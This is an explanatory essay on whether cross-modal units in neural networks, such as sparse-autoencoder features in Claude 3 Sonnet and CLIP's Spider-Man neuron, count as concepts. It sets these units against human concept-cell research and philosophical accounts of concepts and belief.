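# Cross-modal units in neural networks, concepts and the ascription of belief

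## Concepts, cross-modal units and belief

Some artificial neural networks contain units that respond to one particular thing across different kinds of input, such as images and text. For example, a single unit may become active when the network receives a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge, the bridge's name, or a description that doesn't name it. Researchers call such units cross-modal or multimodal, and often speak of them as the network's concepts.

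In philosophy, the word "concept" implies more. Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Concepts*, call concepts the building blocks of thoughts, and on most accounts someone with no concept of a bridge could not believe anything about bridges. So if cross-modal units are concepts, the systems that contain them may have at least part of what belief, knowledge and deception require. Whether they are concepts depends on what is required of a concept, and philosophers have given quite different answers.

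### Neurons, vectors and features

A neural network consists of layers of simple computing elements called neurons. As Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, each neuron multiplies each number it receives from other neurons by a weight, adds up the results and puts the sum through a fixed function. The output is called the neuron's activation. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network does better at some task, and nobody assigns a subject matter to any neuron in the process. For a language model, the basic task is to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text.

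A layer's activation vector is the ordered list of its neurons' activations. A layer of a thousand neurons gives a thousand numbers, which one can treat as a point in a thousand-dimensional space. Each neuron is one axis of that space, and many other directions run at an angle to the axes. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network encodes properties such as furriness as directions, mostly ones at an angle to the axes. On this view, the further the activation vector extends along the furriness direction, the more strongly the network registers furriness in the input. The example comes from Beckmann and Queloz's *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). A direction that responds to one kind of thing is called a feature, and "unit" can refer to either a single neuron or a feature.

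Individual neurons are hard to interpret because they often respond to several things that have no obvious connection. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, attributes this to superposition, the packing of more features into a layer than it has neurons. A layer with a thousand neurons has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Features whose directions are not exactly perpendicular interfere with each other. If two features' directions are 85 degrees apart, for example, full activity in one produces a spurious reading of about 9 per cent in the other. Networks can function despite this interference because few features matter at any one time (text about the Eiffel Tower rarely involves quantum physics) and because later processing can filter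 out weak signals.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A researcher who wants the features therefore has to untangle them, usually with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, much simpler network that expresses each of the first network's activation vectors as a sum of a few features from a very large set. The best-known application is *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's language models.

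The autoencoder has two layers. The first, the encoder, computes how active each candidate feature is. For an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ and feature number $i$,

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}_{i} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\text{enc}}_i\right)$$

The encoder multiplies the entries of $\mathbf{x}$ by learned weights, sums them and adds a constant. The ReLU function sets negative results to zero and leaves positive results unchanged, so a feature can be completely off.

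The second layer, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original vector from the feature activities:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{i}$$

Here $F$ is the number of features, and $\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{i}$ is the vector that gives feature $i$'s direction in activation space. The decoder multiplies each vector by its feature's activity and adds the results to a constant vector.

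Training adjusts all these weights to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\, \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \|\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{i}\| \,\right]$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which penalizes every active feature in proportion to its activity. The number $\lambda$ (5 in this case) sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could just copy the activations and reveal nothing about them, because it has far more features than the layer has dimensions. The penalty includes the arrow's length because training could otherwise halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every activity and doubling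 the length of every arrow.

Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on activations from the middle of the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. About 65 per cent of the features in the largest autoencoder were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

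A person or another language model labels each direction the autoencoder finds, based on the inputs that activate that feature most strongly, and the label can be wrong. The directions also depend to some degree on the autoencoder. *From Found to Designed* (2026) cites large comparisons in which only a fraction of features reappeared when researchers retrained an autoencoder from a different random starting point. For philosophical purposes, a feature is best thought of as an estimate of something the original network uses, and these estimates vary in quality.

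### What "cross-modal" means

A modality here is a form of input, such as text, images or speech. Templeton and colleagues call a feature multimodal if it responds to the same thing in both text and images. Some of their features did so even though the autoencoders that found them had learned from text alone.

A unit can respond to the bridge in several modalities without being specific to it. A unit for famous landmarks, for example, would also become active for photographs of the bridge, its name and descriptions of it. Beckmann and Queloz therefore distinguish sensitivity (the unit is active when the bridge is present) from specificity (the unit reaches its highest activity only when the bridge is present). A claim that a unit is cross-modal for X needs evidence of both.

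Neuroscientists also use the word "cross-modal", and it can mislead. Some of them hold that thinking of an apple partly re-enacts seeing, holding and tasting one, and they posit cross-modal neurons that bind these sensory representations together. Khalidi (2023), in a chapter called *Concepts*, notes that such theorists sometimes call the resulting representations "amodal", meaning not tied to any sense, when "multimodal" would be more accurate. "Cross-modal" describes what makes a unit active and leaves open whether the unit's content derives at all from the senses.

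### Concepts and conceptions

Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, mostly use "concept" in an undemanding sense. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) defines a concept as a human-understandable description of a pattern that a model has learned, such as words that start with "anti-" or legal terminology. *Understanding AI from the Inside* drops the requirement of human understanding and allows that networks may have concepts for which people lack words. On either definition, a unit needs little more than a regular enough pattern of response to be credited with a concept. This is harmless as a way of labelling units, but it can't support an argument about belief.

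Within the field, *From Found to Designed* judges that the features recovered so far "fall far short of human concepts", which are structured, hierarchical and open to new combinations. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) adopts a standard from Freiesleben, on which a unit represents a human concept only if it activates together with the concept and plays the same functional role.

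Philosophers don't agree on what "concept" means either. In *Concepts, Belief, and Perception*, Byrne (2021) lists seven uses of the word, including a word in an inner language, a body of information, an ability to identify things and the meaning of an ordinary noun. The sense most relevant to units inside a network is the prevailing one in cognitive science, where a concept is a mental representation that can serve as a recombinable part of thoughts. For example, the concept of a bridge is part of both the thought that the bridge is long and the thought that the bridge is closed.

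A concept in this sense differs from a conception, which is the body of information that a thinker stores about what the concept refers to. A structural engineer and a tourist can both think about the Golden Gate Bridge, although the engineer's conception includes the load on the cables and the tourist's may include little more than fog and the colour of the towers. If they disagree about how long the bridge is, they are still disagreeing about the same bridge. A concept can keep its reference even when the conception is badly wrong. Someone who thinks the bridge dates from 1890 has a false belief about the Golden Gate Bridge, not a true belief about some other one. A thinker can also have two concepts of one thing without realising it, as Babylonian astronomers did with Venus.

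This matters for networks because a language model that recites the bridge's length, colour and opening date displays a rich conception of the bridge, or something that looks like one. The recital doesn't show whether a single representation connects those facts. A cross-modal unit may be that representation.

The vehicle of a representation is the physical or computational state that does the representing, and its content is what it represents. Ink on a page can represent a bridge without resembling one. Content determines the conditions under which a representation is correct or mistaken. In a network, the vehicle might be activity along a feature's direction. Researchers can measure and change a vehicle, but they cannot measure its content in the same way, and theories of content are attempts to explain what determines it. Different vehicles can also have the same content. The philosopher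 Christopher Peacocke, whom Margolis and Laurence quote, observes that one concept may have different mental representations in different people. A direction in a network and a group of cells in a brain could in principle have the same content.

### What it takes to have a concept

Khalidi distinguishes five questions that research on concepts tends to run together: what kind of thing a concept is, what gives it its content, how thinkers acquire it, what it is to possess it, and what happens when it becomes active. Most data about cross-modal units concern activation, since researchers show the network a bridge and watch the unit respond. Possession is a standing condition, so a person still has the concept of a bridge while asleep. Beckmann and Queloz point out that the counterpart in a network lies in the weights and constants that dispose it to respond as it does.

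What it means to have a concept depends on what one takes concepts to be, and Margolis and Laurence set out three main views. If concepts are mental representations, having one means having the right kind of representation. If they are abilities, having the concept of a cat might mean being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them. If they are abstract objects, roughly the meanings of words, having one means standing in a relation to a meaning, usually called "grasping" it. A unit inside a network is directly relevant to the first view. It could be relevant to the second by explaining an ability, but it is harder to say what it would show about grasping.

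In *Having Concepts*, Fodor (2004) argues that to have the concept of a dog is just to be able to think about dogs *as such*. Suppose that dogs are Granny's favourite animals. Someone can think about Granny's favourite animals without thinking of them as dogs, so such thoughts do not show that the person has the concept of a dog. He rejects the view, which he attributes to most twentieth-century philosophers, that having a concept consists in knowing how to do things, chiefly sorting (telling trees from non-trees) and inferring.

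Byrne adopts this account and observes that "having the concept dog" looks like a relation between a person and a thing. But the phrase may be an idiom, like "for Jerry's sake", which doesn't refer to a thing called a sake. Philosophers can then agree that people have the concept of a dog but disagree over whether having it requires a dog symbol in the head. Likewise, a machine might have a very good dog unit without having the concept, or have the concept without any single dog unit.

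### The argument from units to beliefs

The route from a cross-modal unit to a believing, knowing or lying machine can now go into steps, for some thing or property X:

1. A unit in the system responds to X across modalities.
2. So the unit represents X.
3. So the system has the concept X.
4. So the system can have thoughts about X.
5. So the system can believe, know or lie about X.

Each step needs its own support, because it can fail even when all the earlier steps hold. The published argument closest to the first half is probably Beckmann and Queloz's. They argue from a cross-modal feature to a functional analogue of conceptual understanding, but they require more than the feature's responses. The feature must also be specific and play a causal role in what the model does, and there must be a difference between applying it correctly and incorrectly.

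Part of their reason is that responding to something may not amount to representing it. Any model that learns to predict sequences produced by a complicated process will compress them, and efficient compression requires internal variables that correlate with variables in the process. Text about the world mentions the Golden Gate Bridge fairly often, so we should expect something in the model to correlate with mentions of the bridge, whether or not anything in the model is *about* the bridge.

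Representing X may not be enough for having the concept X. The best-known counterexample comes from human vision. On David Marr's theory, early stages of visual processing represent "zero-crossings", mathematical markers that help the brain find edges, but the average person has no concept of a zero-crossing. Linguists likewise credit speakers with representations of grammatical rules that those speakers could not state. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) attributes the difference to the isolation of such states from the person's beliefs and reasoning. Some philosophers, including John McDowell, reply that these states have content only in an "as if" sense. On either view, part of a thinker can register, in some sense, something for which the thinker has no concept. A unit in a middle layer of a language model could likewise register something for which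 the model has no concept.

How hard it is to get from concept to thought depends on how "concept" is defined. If having the concept of a dog means being able to think about dogs as such, as Fodor holds, then step 4 follows automatically and all the difficulty lies in step 3. If it only requires sorting dogs from non-dogs, step 3 is easy and step 4 is hard. Byrne goes further than Fodor and equates having the concept with having some belief about dogs as such, so establishing step 3 already establishes belief. The choice of definition changes which step needs the most argument, but doesn't reduce the amount of argument needed overall.

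The last step, ascribing a belief, takes more than finding a single concept. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, separates finding out which concepts a system is using from finding out its propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing or wanting that something be the case. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if researchers know which of the two it is, the system might have that proposition as a goal, a prediction, or something assumed for the sake of argument. Knowing and lying require still more, and Templeton and colleagues, who found features related to lying, warn against reading too much into the existence of such features.

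### Why belief seems to need concepts

Despite so many gaps, there is a reason to look for beliefs by way of concepts, which is that beliefs appear to have parts. The belief that the Golden Gate Bridge is orange, for example, seems to need a concept of the bridge and a concept of orange. If a visitor recognises the bridge but has never distinguished orange from red, one could fairly say that she believes the bridge is red. Saying that she believes it is orange would credit her with a distinction she doesn't draw, even though she is looking at an orange bridge.

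*Nonconceptual Mental Content* calls the general form of this thought the conceptual constraint, which requires that a specification of what someone believes use only concepts that the person possesses. This is because a report of a belief should be faithful to how the believer takes the world to be, which depends on the concepts he or she has. For example, a man who believes that his car is in the driveway does not believe something about a cloud of particles, even if a description of the particles would pick out the same fact.

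The constraint makes concepts necessary for belief but not sufficient, since plenty of people have the concepts of the bridge and of orange but have never considered what colour the bridge is. Evidence of a bridge unit and an orange unit would at best show that a system has the concepts it needs to believe that the bridge is orange. The constraint is more useful for ruling beliefs out. If a system lacks the concept of the bridge, it has no beliefs about the bridge as such, however fluent its sentences.

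Not everyone accepts the constraint. Robert Stalnaker and others identify the content of a belief with the set of possible worlds, or ways things could be, in which the belief is true. On this view, to believe that the bridge is orange is to take the actual world to be one of the worlds in which it is orange. A set of worlds is not made up of concepts. Someone who holds this view can still say that believers need concepts, but they have to base that claim on what believing is, not on the structure of what is believed.

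### Six demands

Philosophers who agree that belief requires concepts still disagree over what it takes to have one. Six demands recur in their accounts:

- A representation must have the right connection to the world, a causal or historical tie to X that makes X the thing it is about.
- The system must put the representation to causal use, so that changing it would change behaviour towards X in an intelligible way.
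- The thinker must be disposed to draw some of the inferences that the concept licenses, as from "she swallowed a tree" to "she swallowed something vegetable", an example from Fodor, who rejects the demand.
- The concept must keep contact with the senses, because on this view its content comes from perception, movement and feeling.
- The thinker must be able to recombine concepts freely, which Gareth Evans made precise as the Generality Constraint: whoever can think that a is F and that b is G can also think that a is G and that b is F.
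- The whole thinker must have the relevant abilities, such as telling cats from other animals and reasoning about them, whatever the parts inside happen to do.

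## Concept cells in the human brain

Neuroscientists have found single cells in the human brain, called concept cells, that respond to a celebrity's face, written name and spoken name. The researchers who found a Spider-Man neuron in the artificial network CLIP compared it to these cells. People are a good test of how much finding such a unit can show, because nobody doubts that they have concepts and whatever abilities a whole thinker needs.

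### Recording from single neurons

The evidence comes from people with severe epilepsy, because surgeons don't implant electrodes in healthy brains just for research. Rey, Ison and colleagues (2014) explain in *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* that drugs fail to control seizures in about a quarter of people with epilepsy, and that surgeons can help some of them by removing the tissue where the seizures start. If scans and scalp recordings don't locate that tissue, surgeons place thin electrodes deep in the brain and wait for seizures, for a few days to a couple of weeks. They often place the electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and the amygdala and is essential for forming new memories.

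Wires 40 micrometres wide stick out a few millimetres from the tip of each electrode and pick up the electrical spikes of nearby neurons. Several neurons usually contribute to one wire's signal, so a program sorts the spikes by their shape. On one wire, a cell that produced about 1 per cent of 17,439 spikes fired selectively to a picture of the Taj Mahal, which the unsorted recording could not have shown. Where the program can't separate neighbouring cells, researchers count them as one, so a "unit" in these experiments may be more than one neuron.

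In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight patients. In a morning session, they showed each patient about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects, six times each, to find units that responded. In a later session, they showed three to eight different pictures of each thing that had produced a response. Of 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and those 132 responded on average to less than 3 per cent of the pictures.

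The best-known cell responded to all seven pictures of Jennifer Aniston alone and to almost none of the others in a set of 87. It did not respond to pictures of her with Brad Pitt. In another patient, a cell responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and the words "Halle Berry", but not to pictures of Catwoman that did not show Berry.

Examples like these are easy to cherry-pick, so the researchers also scored each unit. The score is, in effect, the chance that a random picture of the person excites the unit more than a random picture of something else. A unit whose response didn't depend on identity would score about 0.5, and a perfect one would score 1. The researchers called a unit invariant only if its score was higher than those for 99 random groups of pictures. Fifty-one of the 132 units met this criterion, with a median score of 0.94.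 Only eight units responded selectively to both an individual and that individual's written name.

Quian Quiroga and three co-authors added spoken names to the stimuli in *Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (2009). According to National Geographic's *Your brain on Oprah and Saddam*, they recorded over 750 neurons in seven patients, using three pictures of each person or thing and its written and spoken name. One cell in the hippocampus responded to pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey, her written name and her name spoken by a computer. It responded more weakly to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. Five neurons responded to one or more of the researchers, whom the patients had never met before the study, so a day or two must be enough for such responses to form.

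Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, recorded 1,415 units in 17 patients and found 314 that responded to exactly one picture. Only 86 of these (about 27 per cent) also responded to the written name. They made up 40 of 93 in the amygdala, 31 of 98 in the hippocampus and 15 of 123 in the parahippocampal cortex, which lies next to the hippocampus. Testing with pictures alone would therefore overcount concept cells by a factor of nearly four.

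Concept cells can fire without a stimulus. Niediek and colleagues' patients memorised a short story built around the pictures that their own cells responded to most strongly, and then retold it. Cells in the amygdala and hippocampus fired more in the seconds before their pictures appeared as feedback, when nothing on the screen related to those pictures. Pieter Roelfsema's group has found that a pronoun can also activate concept cells. In an example that Roelfsema gives in Quanta Magazine's *Concept Cells Help Your Brain Abstract Information and Build Memories*, "he" activates the cells for Shrek when it refers to Shrek. This is more impressive than responding to a name, because "he" has no fixed connection with Shrek.

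### Content and context

A representation that can be combined with others to form different thoughts should stay the same when the rest of the thought changes. It wasn't obvious that concept cells would be this stable, since hippocampal cells in rats and monkeys tend to respond differently when the surroundings or the task change.

Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, used stories to test whether context changes how these cells respond. In one story, the narrator meets Jackie Chan at the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas. A second story put Chan in a quite different time and place, and two more featured another celebrity. Among 737 units in nine patients, 33 distinguished between the two people (or, in five cases, two places). Of these, 32 did not respond differently between the two stories about the person or place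 they responded to. When patients retold the stories, none of the 22 units that the researchers could still analyse distinguished between those two stories. A program that used the firing of all the cells together could identify the person 84 per cent of the time but the story only 46 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50 per cent.

Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none, especially with so few cells. The researchers therefore also tested for equivalence. Such a test can be inconclusive, but the responses to the two stories counted as equivalent in at least 95 per cent of cases.

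People remember which story was which, so something in the brain must register context. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, looked for it in 16 patients. Each trial began with a question, such as "Bigger?", "Older?" or "Like better?". The patient then saw two pictures in turn and chose the one that best answered the question. The same four pictures appeared under all five questions, so the researchers could separate a cell's response to a picture, such as a biscuit, from its response to the question.

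Of 3,109 neurons, 597 fired differently depending on the picture and 200 depending on the question. Only 73 did both. Fifty responded to particular combinations of picture and question, such as one that fired to a train only when the question was about brightness. The question cells also generalised across pictures. A program trained to identify the question while patients looked at some pictures was right 76 per cent of the time with other pictures, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

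Firing patterns from the question returned when the pictures appeared, so question cells and picture cells were active together. Question cells in the hippocampus tended to fire about 40 milliseconds after picture cells in the entorhinal cortex, which sends input to the hippocampus. This tendency was absent before the experiment and persisted afterwards, as one would expect if the task had strengthened connections between the cells. However, the result rests on 40 pairs of neurons from four patients, only two of whom showed a significant effect individually.

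About one in eight of the picture cells in this experiment varied with the question, compared with one in 33 in the story experiment. The difference may arise because a new question changes what the patient has to think about when looking at a biscuit, while a new story changes the context in which Jackie Chan appears.

An earlier experiment makes it plausible that what the patient is thinking matters a lot. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021), in *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, used a similar comparison task and found a cell that responded to a picture of a tie. When the tie came first and a strawberry second, the cell also fired to the strawberry, with a delay, but only if the patient had to compare the two. It did not fire to the strawberry if the patient was merely counting red crosses between the pictures. Thirty-three of 61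 concept cells behaved like this. Although the tie cell didn't respond only to pictures of ties, it was probably specific to the patient having a tie in mind, which is the more relevant standard for a concept.

### Why they are not grandmother cells

In 1969 the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told his students about a fictional surgeon who removed every cell that represented a patient's mother and then moved on to grandmothers. "Grandmother cell" became the usual, often mocking, term for a neuron that represents one particular person or thing. Charles Gross defined it as a neuron that responds "only to a specific, complex, and meaningful stimulus" (quoted in Roy 2013, *An extension of the localist representation theory*).

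Many cells respond to each person, although people often take the term "concept cell" to imply that only one does. If only one of the roughly one billion neurons in the medial temporal lobe responded to Jennifer Aniston, researchers would have had practically no chance of placing a wire next to it. In their 2014 review, Rey and colleagues report an estimate, based on the number of cells, pictures and responses in a typical session, that fewer than a million cells represent each item and that each cell helps represent 50 to 150 items. Both numbers are upper bounds because researchers favour pictures that matter to the patient, which are the most likely to get a response, and probably miss the most selective cells. In this arrangement, which neuroscientists call sparse coding, a small proportion of cells represents each item and the groups can overlap.

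Cells that respond to more than one person tend to respond to people who are associated with each other. Besides the cell for Winfrey and Goldberg, others responded to both Aniston and Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, or to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda. If the groups of cells for associated people overlap, activity in one group can spread to the other, which might be how the thought of one person brings another to mind.

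Roy nevertheless argues that grandmother cells exist. Roy counts a category as an abstract concept, so a cell for animals or houses qualifies. By that reasoning, the cell that responds to Luke Skywalker and Yoda could be a Jedi cell. This is hard to refute, but it makes the claim rather weak, because almost any handful of responses out of a hundred pictures will fit some category. The recordings don't settle whether the famous hippocampal cell represents Oprah Winfrey and also responds somewhat to people the patient associates with her, or represents a wider class of which she is the best example. So even in a human brain, knowing what makes a cell fire leaves some doubt about what it represents.

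### From the cell to the concept

A patient with an Oprah neuron does have the concept of Oprah Winfrey, but it is reasonable to believe this because the patient recognises her, not because of the neuron. The researchers already knew that their patients recognised the people in the pictures. According to Quanta Magazine, Quian Quiroga began with photographs of scientists such as Richard Feynman, and switched to better-known faces when patients couldn't identify the scientists.

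One of the 2005 patients shows how much the interpretation of a cell can depend on this background knowledge. The patient mistook the Baha'i Temple for the Sydney Opera House. A unit in the patient's hippocampus fired to pictures of both buildings and to the words "Sydney Opera", but not to "Eiffel Tower". Quian Quiroga and colleagues sensibly treated all the pictures as pictures of one landmark, since the patient saw them that way. But this means that they used the patient's judgement to interpret the cell. If the patient had been unable to speak or point, the researchers would have had little reason to conclude that the cell responded to the Sydney Opera House, sometimes in error, rather than to either of the two buildings.

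It is also unclear how closely a cell's firing corresponds to the patient's thinking. In earlier experiments reviewed by Rey and colleagues, cells responded to briefly shown pictures only when patients recognised them. Reber, Faber and colleagues (2017) found in *Single-Neuron Correlates of Conscious Perception in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* that cells also responded to pictures patients did not consciously see, though later and more weakly. If they are right, an Oprah neuron can fire when the patient is unaware of having seen her.

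It is easier to show that thinking about a person can make a concept cell fire than to show that the cell's firing can cause the thought. In an experiment by Moran Cerf and colleagues, which Roy describes, patients looked at two overlaid images whose visibility depended on the firing of four of their own neurons. By concentrating on the target image, they made it prevail in 69 per cent of 864 trials. Testing for an effect of the cell on thought would require a different experiment, in which the cell was switched on.

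### Concepts as abilities of a thinker

In *Mental Acts* (1957), Peter Geach defended the view that concepts are abilities that people exercise when they make judgements. The abilities that make up the concept of Oprah Winfrey would include understanding questions about her and working out that if she is in Chicago then she isn't in Paris. A neuron can fire more or less often, but it can do neither of these things, so if concepts are abilities, it was a mistake to look for one in a cell.

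In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), Max Bennett and Peter Hacker define the mereological fallacy as crediting a part of an animal with what only the whole animal can do. They argue that brains do not decide or believe things, and presumably a cell does not know who Oprah Winfrey is either. Neurons are still relevant. In Anthony Kenny's example, whisky can intoxicate people because it contains alcohol, but its power to intoxicate is not one of its ingredients. Similarly, concept cells might be part of what gives a person the ability to think about Winfrey without being that ability.

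Someone who takes concepts to be mental representations can still agree that thinkers, not cells, possess concepts. Even if the concept is a symbol in the head, it is the person who uses it to think about Winfrey. The two sides disagree about whether a cell, or more plausibly a large group of cells, could *be* a concept that the thinker possesses. If it could, the thinker should lose the concept when those cells are removed.

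Brain damage provides a rough test. In *Differential Effects of Early Hippocampal Pathology on Episodic and Semantic Memory* (1997), Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people with damage to both hippocampi, one from birth and the others from the ages of four and nine. They had very poor memory for daily events, but all three went to mainstream schools, and their language, literacy and factual knowledge were low average to average. John Gardiner and colleagues later found that one of them, Jon, could learn new facts with repetition, although more slowly than other people (2008).

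These cases are less decisive than they look, because the damage left some hippocampal tissue in place and 55 of the 86 concept cells that Niediek and colleagues found were outside the hippocampus. The amnesic patient H.M. provides some of the missing evidence, since his damage extended beyond the hippocampus. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of his medial temporal lobe on both sides, including most of the amygdala and a large part of the hippocampus. He could still talk sensibly about people and things he had known before, but he learned few new facts. People can apparently keep old concepts without most of the tissue that contains concept cells, and acquire new ones with a badly damaged hippocampus. It is still unknown whether anyone could acquire concepts with no concept cells at all.

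Researchers who study the cells reasonably reply that the cells were never supposed to contain everything a person knows about Winfrey, and may work more like an index. Rey, Gori and colleagues argue in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity* that the cells mostly lack sensory detail, which the neocortex supplies, and that a full memory needs both the cells and the detail. When someone meets a friend in a café, the brain can then link a few cells for the friend to a few cells for the café, without linking every detail of one to every detail of the other. This fits well with the amnesic patients, who keep their general knowledge but can't attach it to particular occasions. On this view, however, the cells are not concepts in any full sense. If they index concepts for memory, the concepts have to depend on something besides the cells.

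The invariance of these cells shows that, at some stage, information about a person converges on the same cells whether it arrived as a face, a printed word or a sound. That rules out any explanation in terms of shape, colour or pitch. It doesn't by itself show that the cells represent a concept, and animal experiments suggest some caution. *The Theory of Localist Representation and of a Purely Abstract Cognitive System* describes carrion crows that learned to match sounds with pictures, and cells in their brains whose activity reflected the learned pairs across both senses. One could say that such a crow has a concept covering both the sound and the picture, but it is at least as natural to say that it has learned that the two go together. Deciding between these descriptions would require finding out what else the crow can do with the connection.

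## CLIP's Spider-Man neuron

In January 2021, the AI company OpenAI announced CLIP, a neural network that matches images with captions. Two months later, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) described neurons in CLIP that behave rather like human concept cells. One responds to photographs of spiders, an image of the word "spider", and the comic-book hero Spider-Man, in costume or in drawings.

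When a patient mistook the Baha'i Temple for the Sydney Opera House, researchers could use that judgement to interpret the cell that fired. CLIP only matches images with captions, so researchers have no comparable judgement to use, and any claim about what its neuron represents has to rest on a theory of content.

### Two encoders

CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder turns each image into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and a text encoder turns each caption into an embedding of the same length. The similarity of image $I$ and caption $T$ is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, $f(I)$ and $g(T)$:

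$$s(I,T) = \frac{f(I)\cdot g(T)}{\|f(I)\|\,\|g(T)\|}$$

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images and their captions, in batches. For image number $i$ in a batch of $N$ pairs, the loss is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp\left(s(I_i,T_i)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\left(s(I_i,T_j)/\tau\right)}$$

A corresponding term does the same for each caption, and $\tau$ sets how much small differences in similarity affect the loss. Training lowers this loss by making each image more similar to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch.

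The loss depends only on which caption came with which image. CLIP presumably learned to read text in images because captions sometimes repeat it. If the caption of a photograph of a shop repeats the words on the shop's sign, an encoder that registers those words will match the image to its caption better than one that ignores them.

To classify an image, a user writes a caption for each possible label, such as "a photo of a spider", and picks the caption that CLIP rates most similar to the image. This needs no further training, but CLIP is bad at distinguishing captions that contain the same words in a different order.

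### Words as pictures

The Spider-Man neuron is in CLIP's image encoder. The text encoder has its own neurons and sends no input to this one, so typing "spider" as a caption would not affect it. The neuron responds to the word "spider" when the word appears in an image.

This neuron therefore responds only to images, so "cross-modal" describes it only loosely. The features that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude meet a stricter standard, because they respond to actual text as well as to images. Goh and colleagues suggest that the match between CLIP's two encoders could count as a further kind of multimodality, but they find it less interesting because CLIP is trained to produce that match.

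Still, the written word "spider" looks nothing like a spider, so the neuron can't be responding to a shared shape or colour. The fairest comparison is with a human concept cell that researchers have tested only on pictures and printed names, both of which reach it through the eyes. Choksi, VanRullen and colleagues (2022), in *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus*, also found some similarity at a coarser scale, where multimodal networks as a group matched activity in the human hippocampus better than networks for images or text alone.

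### Finding the neuron, and not finding San Francisco

Goh and colleagues relied mainly on two methods. Feature visualisation repeatedly adjusts the pixels of an image to make a neuron more active, until the image shows what activates it most. Dataset examples are the images in a large collection that activate the neuron most strongly. Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh first noticed the Spider-Man neuron among these examples. The team also sampled 50 neurons from the same layer and could interpret 76 per cent of them. Another 18 per cent responded to several unrelated things, and the team could not make sense of the remaining 6 per cent.

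Both methods pick out what activates a neuron most strongly, which can be unrepresentative of its other responses. One neuron responded most strongly to flags, country names and other national symbols of East Africa. When the researchers labelled over 400 images that activated it to different degrees, they found that medium responses were much more common and were mostly to people's ethnicity. They also labelled about 650 images for a Donald Trump neuron. Over 90 per cent of the images that activated it very strongly (more than 30 standard deviations above zero) were related to Trump, but it also responded more weakly to associates such as Mike Pence. The Spider-Man neuron likewise responds to other heroes and villains from the films and comics.

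A search for individual neurons can also miss things that the network can detect. OpenAI staff noticed that CLIP could often recognise that their own photographs were taken in San Francisco, and sometimes in which neighbourhood. They looked for a San Francisco neuron but didn't find one, and San Francisco didn't seem to break down into units such as "California" and "city" either. They suspected that the information was encoded as a direction in activation space or in some more complicated structure. If CLIP's concepts were its individual neurons, it would have a concept of Spider-Man but not of San Francisco, which is implausible given how well it recognises the city.

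### Spider, Spider-Man or the word?

The Spider-Man neuron might represent spiders, and respond to Spider-Man and the word "spider" by mistake or by association. Or it might represent anything that is a spider, Spider-Man or the word "spider", in which case all these responses are correct. Philosophers call the difficulty of ruling out the second kind of interpretation the disjunction problem, because a disjunction is a statement that joins alternatives with "or".

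The invented numbers in this table illustrate the problem. They describe a million images and how many of them make the neuron fire, meaning that its activity passes some threshold.

| What the image shows | Images | Share that make the neuron fire | Firings | Share of all firings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A spider | 300 | 90% | 270 | 27% |
| Spider-Man | 500 | 95% | 475 | 47% |
| The word "spider" | 200 | 80% | 160 | 16% |
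| Anything else | 999,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 10% |

If the neuron fires, there is a 27 per cent chance that the image shows a spider. There is a 90 per cent chance that it shows a spider, Spider-Man or the word "spider", so firing is a much better guide to the disjunction than to any one of its parts. But there is no reason to limit the list to these three. If the remaining images show cobwebs, crabs and chandeliers, adding these takes the figure to 100 per cent. The neuron then represents whatever makes it fire and can never misrepresent anything. This is a problem because representation seems to require the possibility of misrepresentation.

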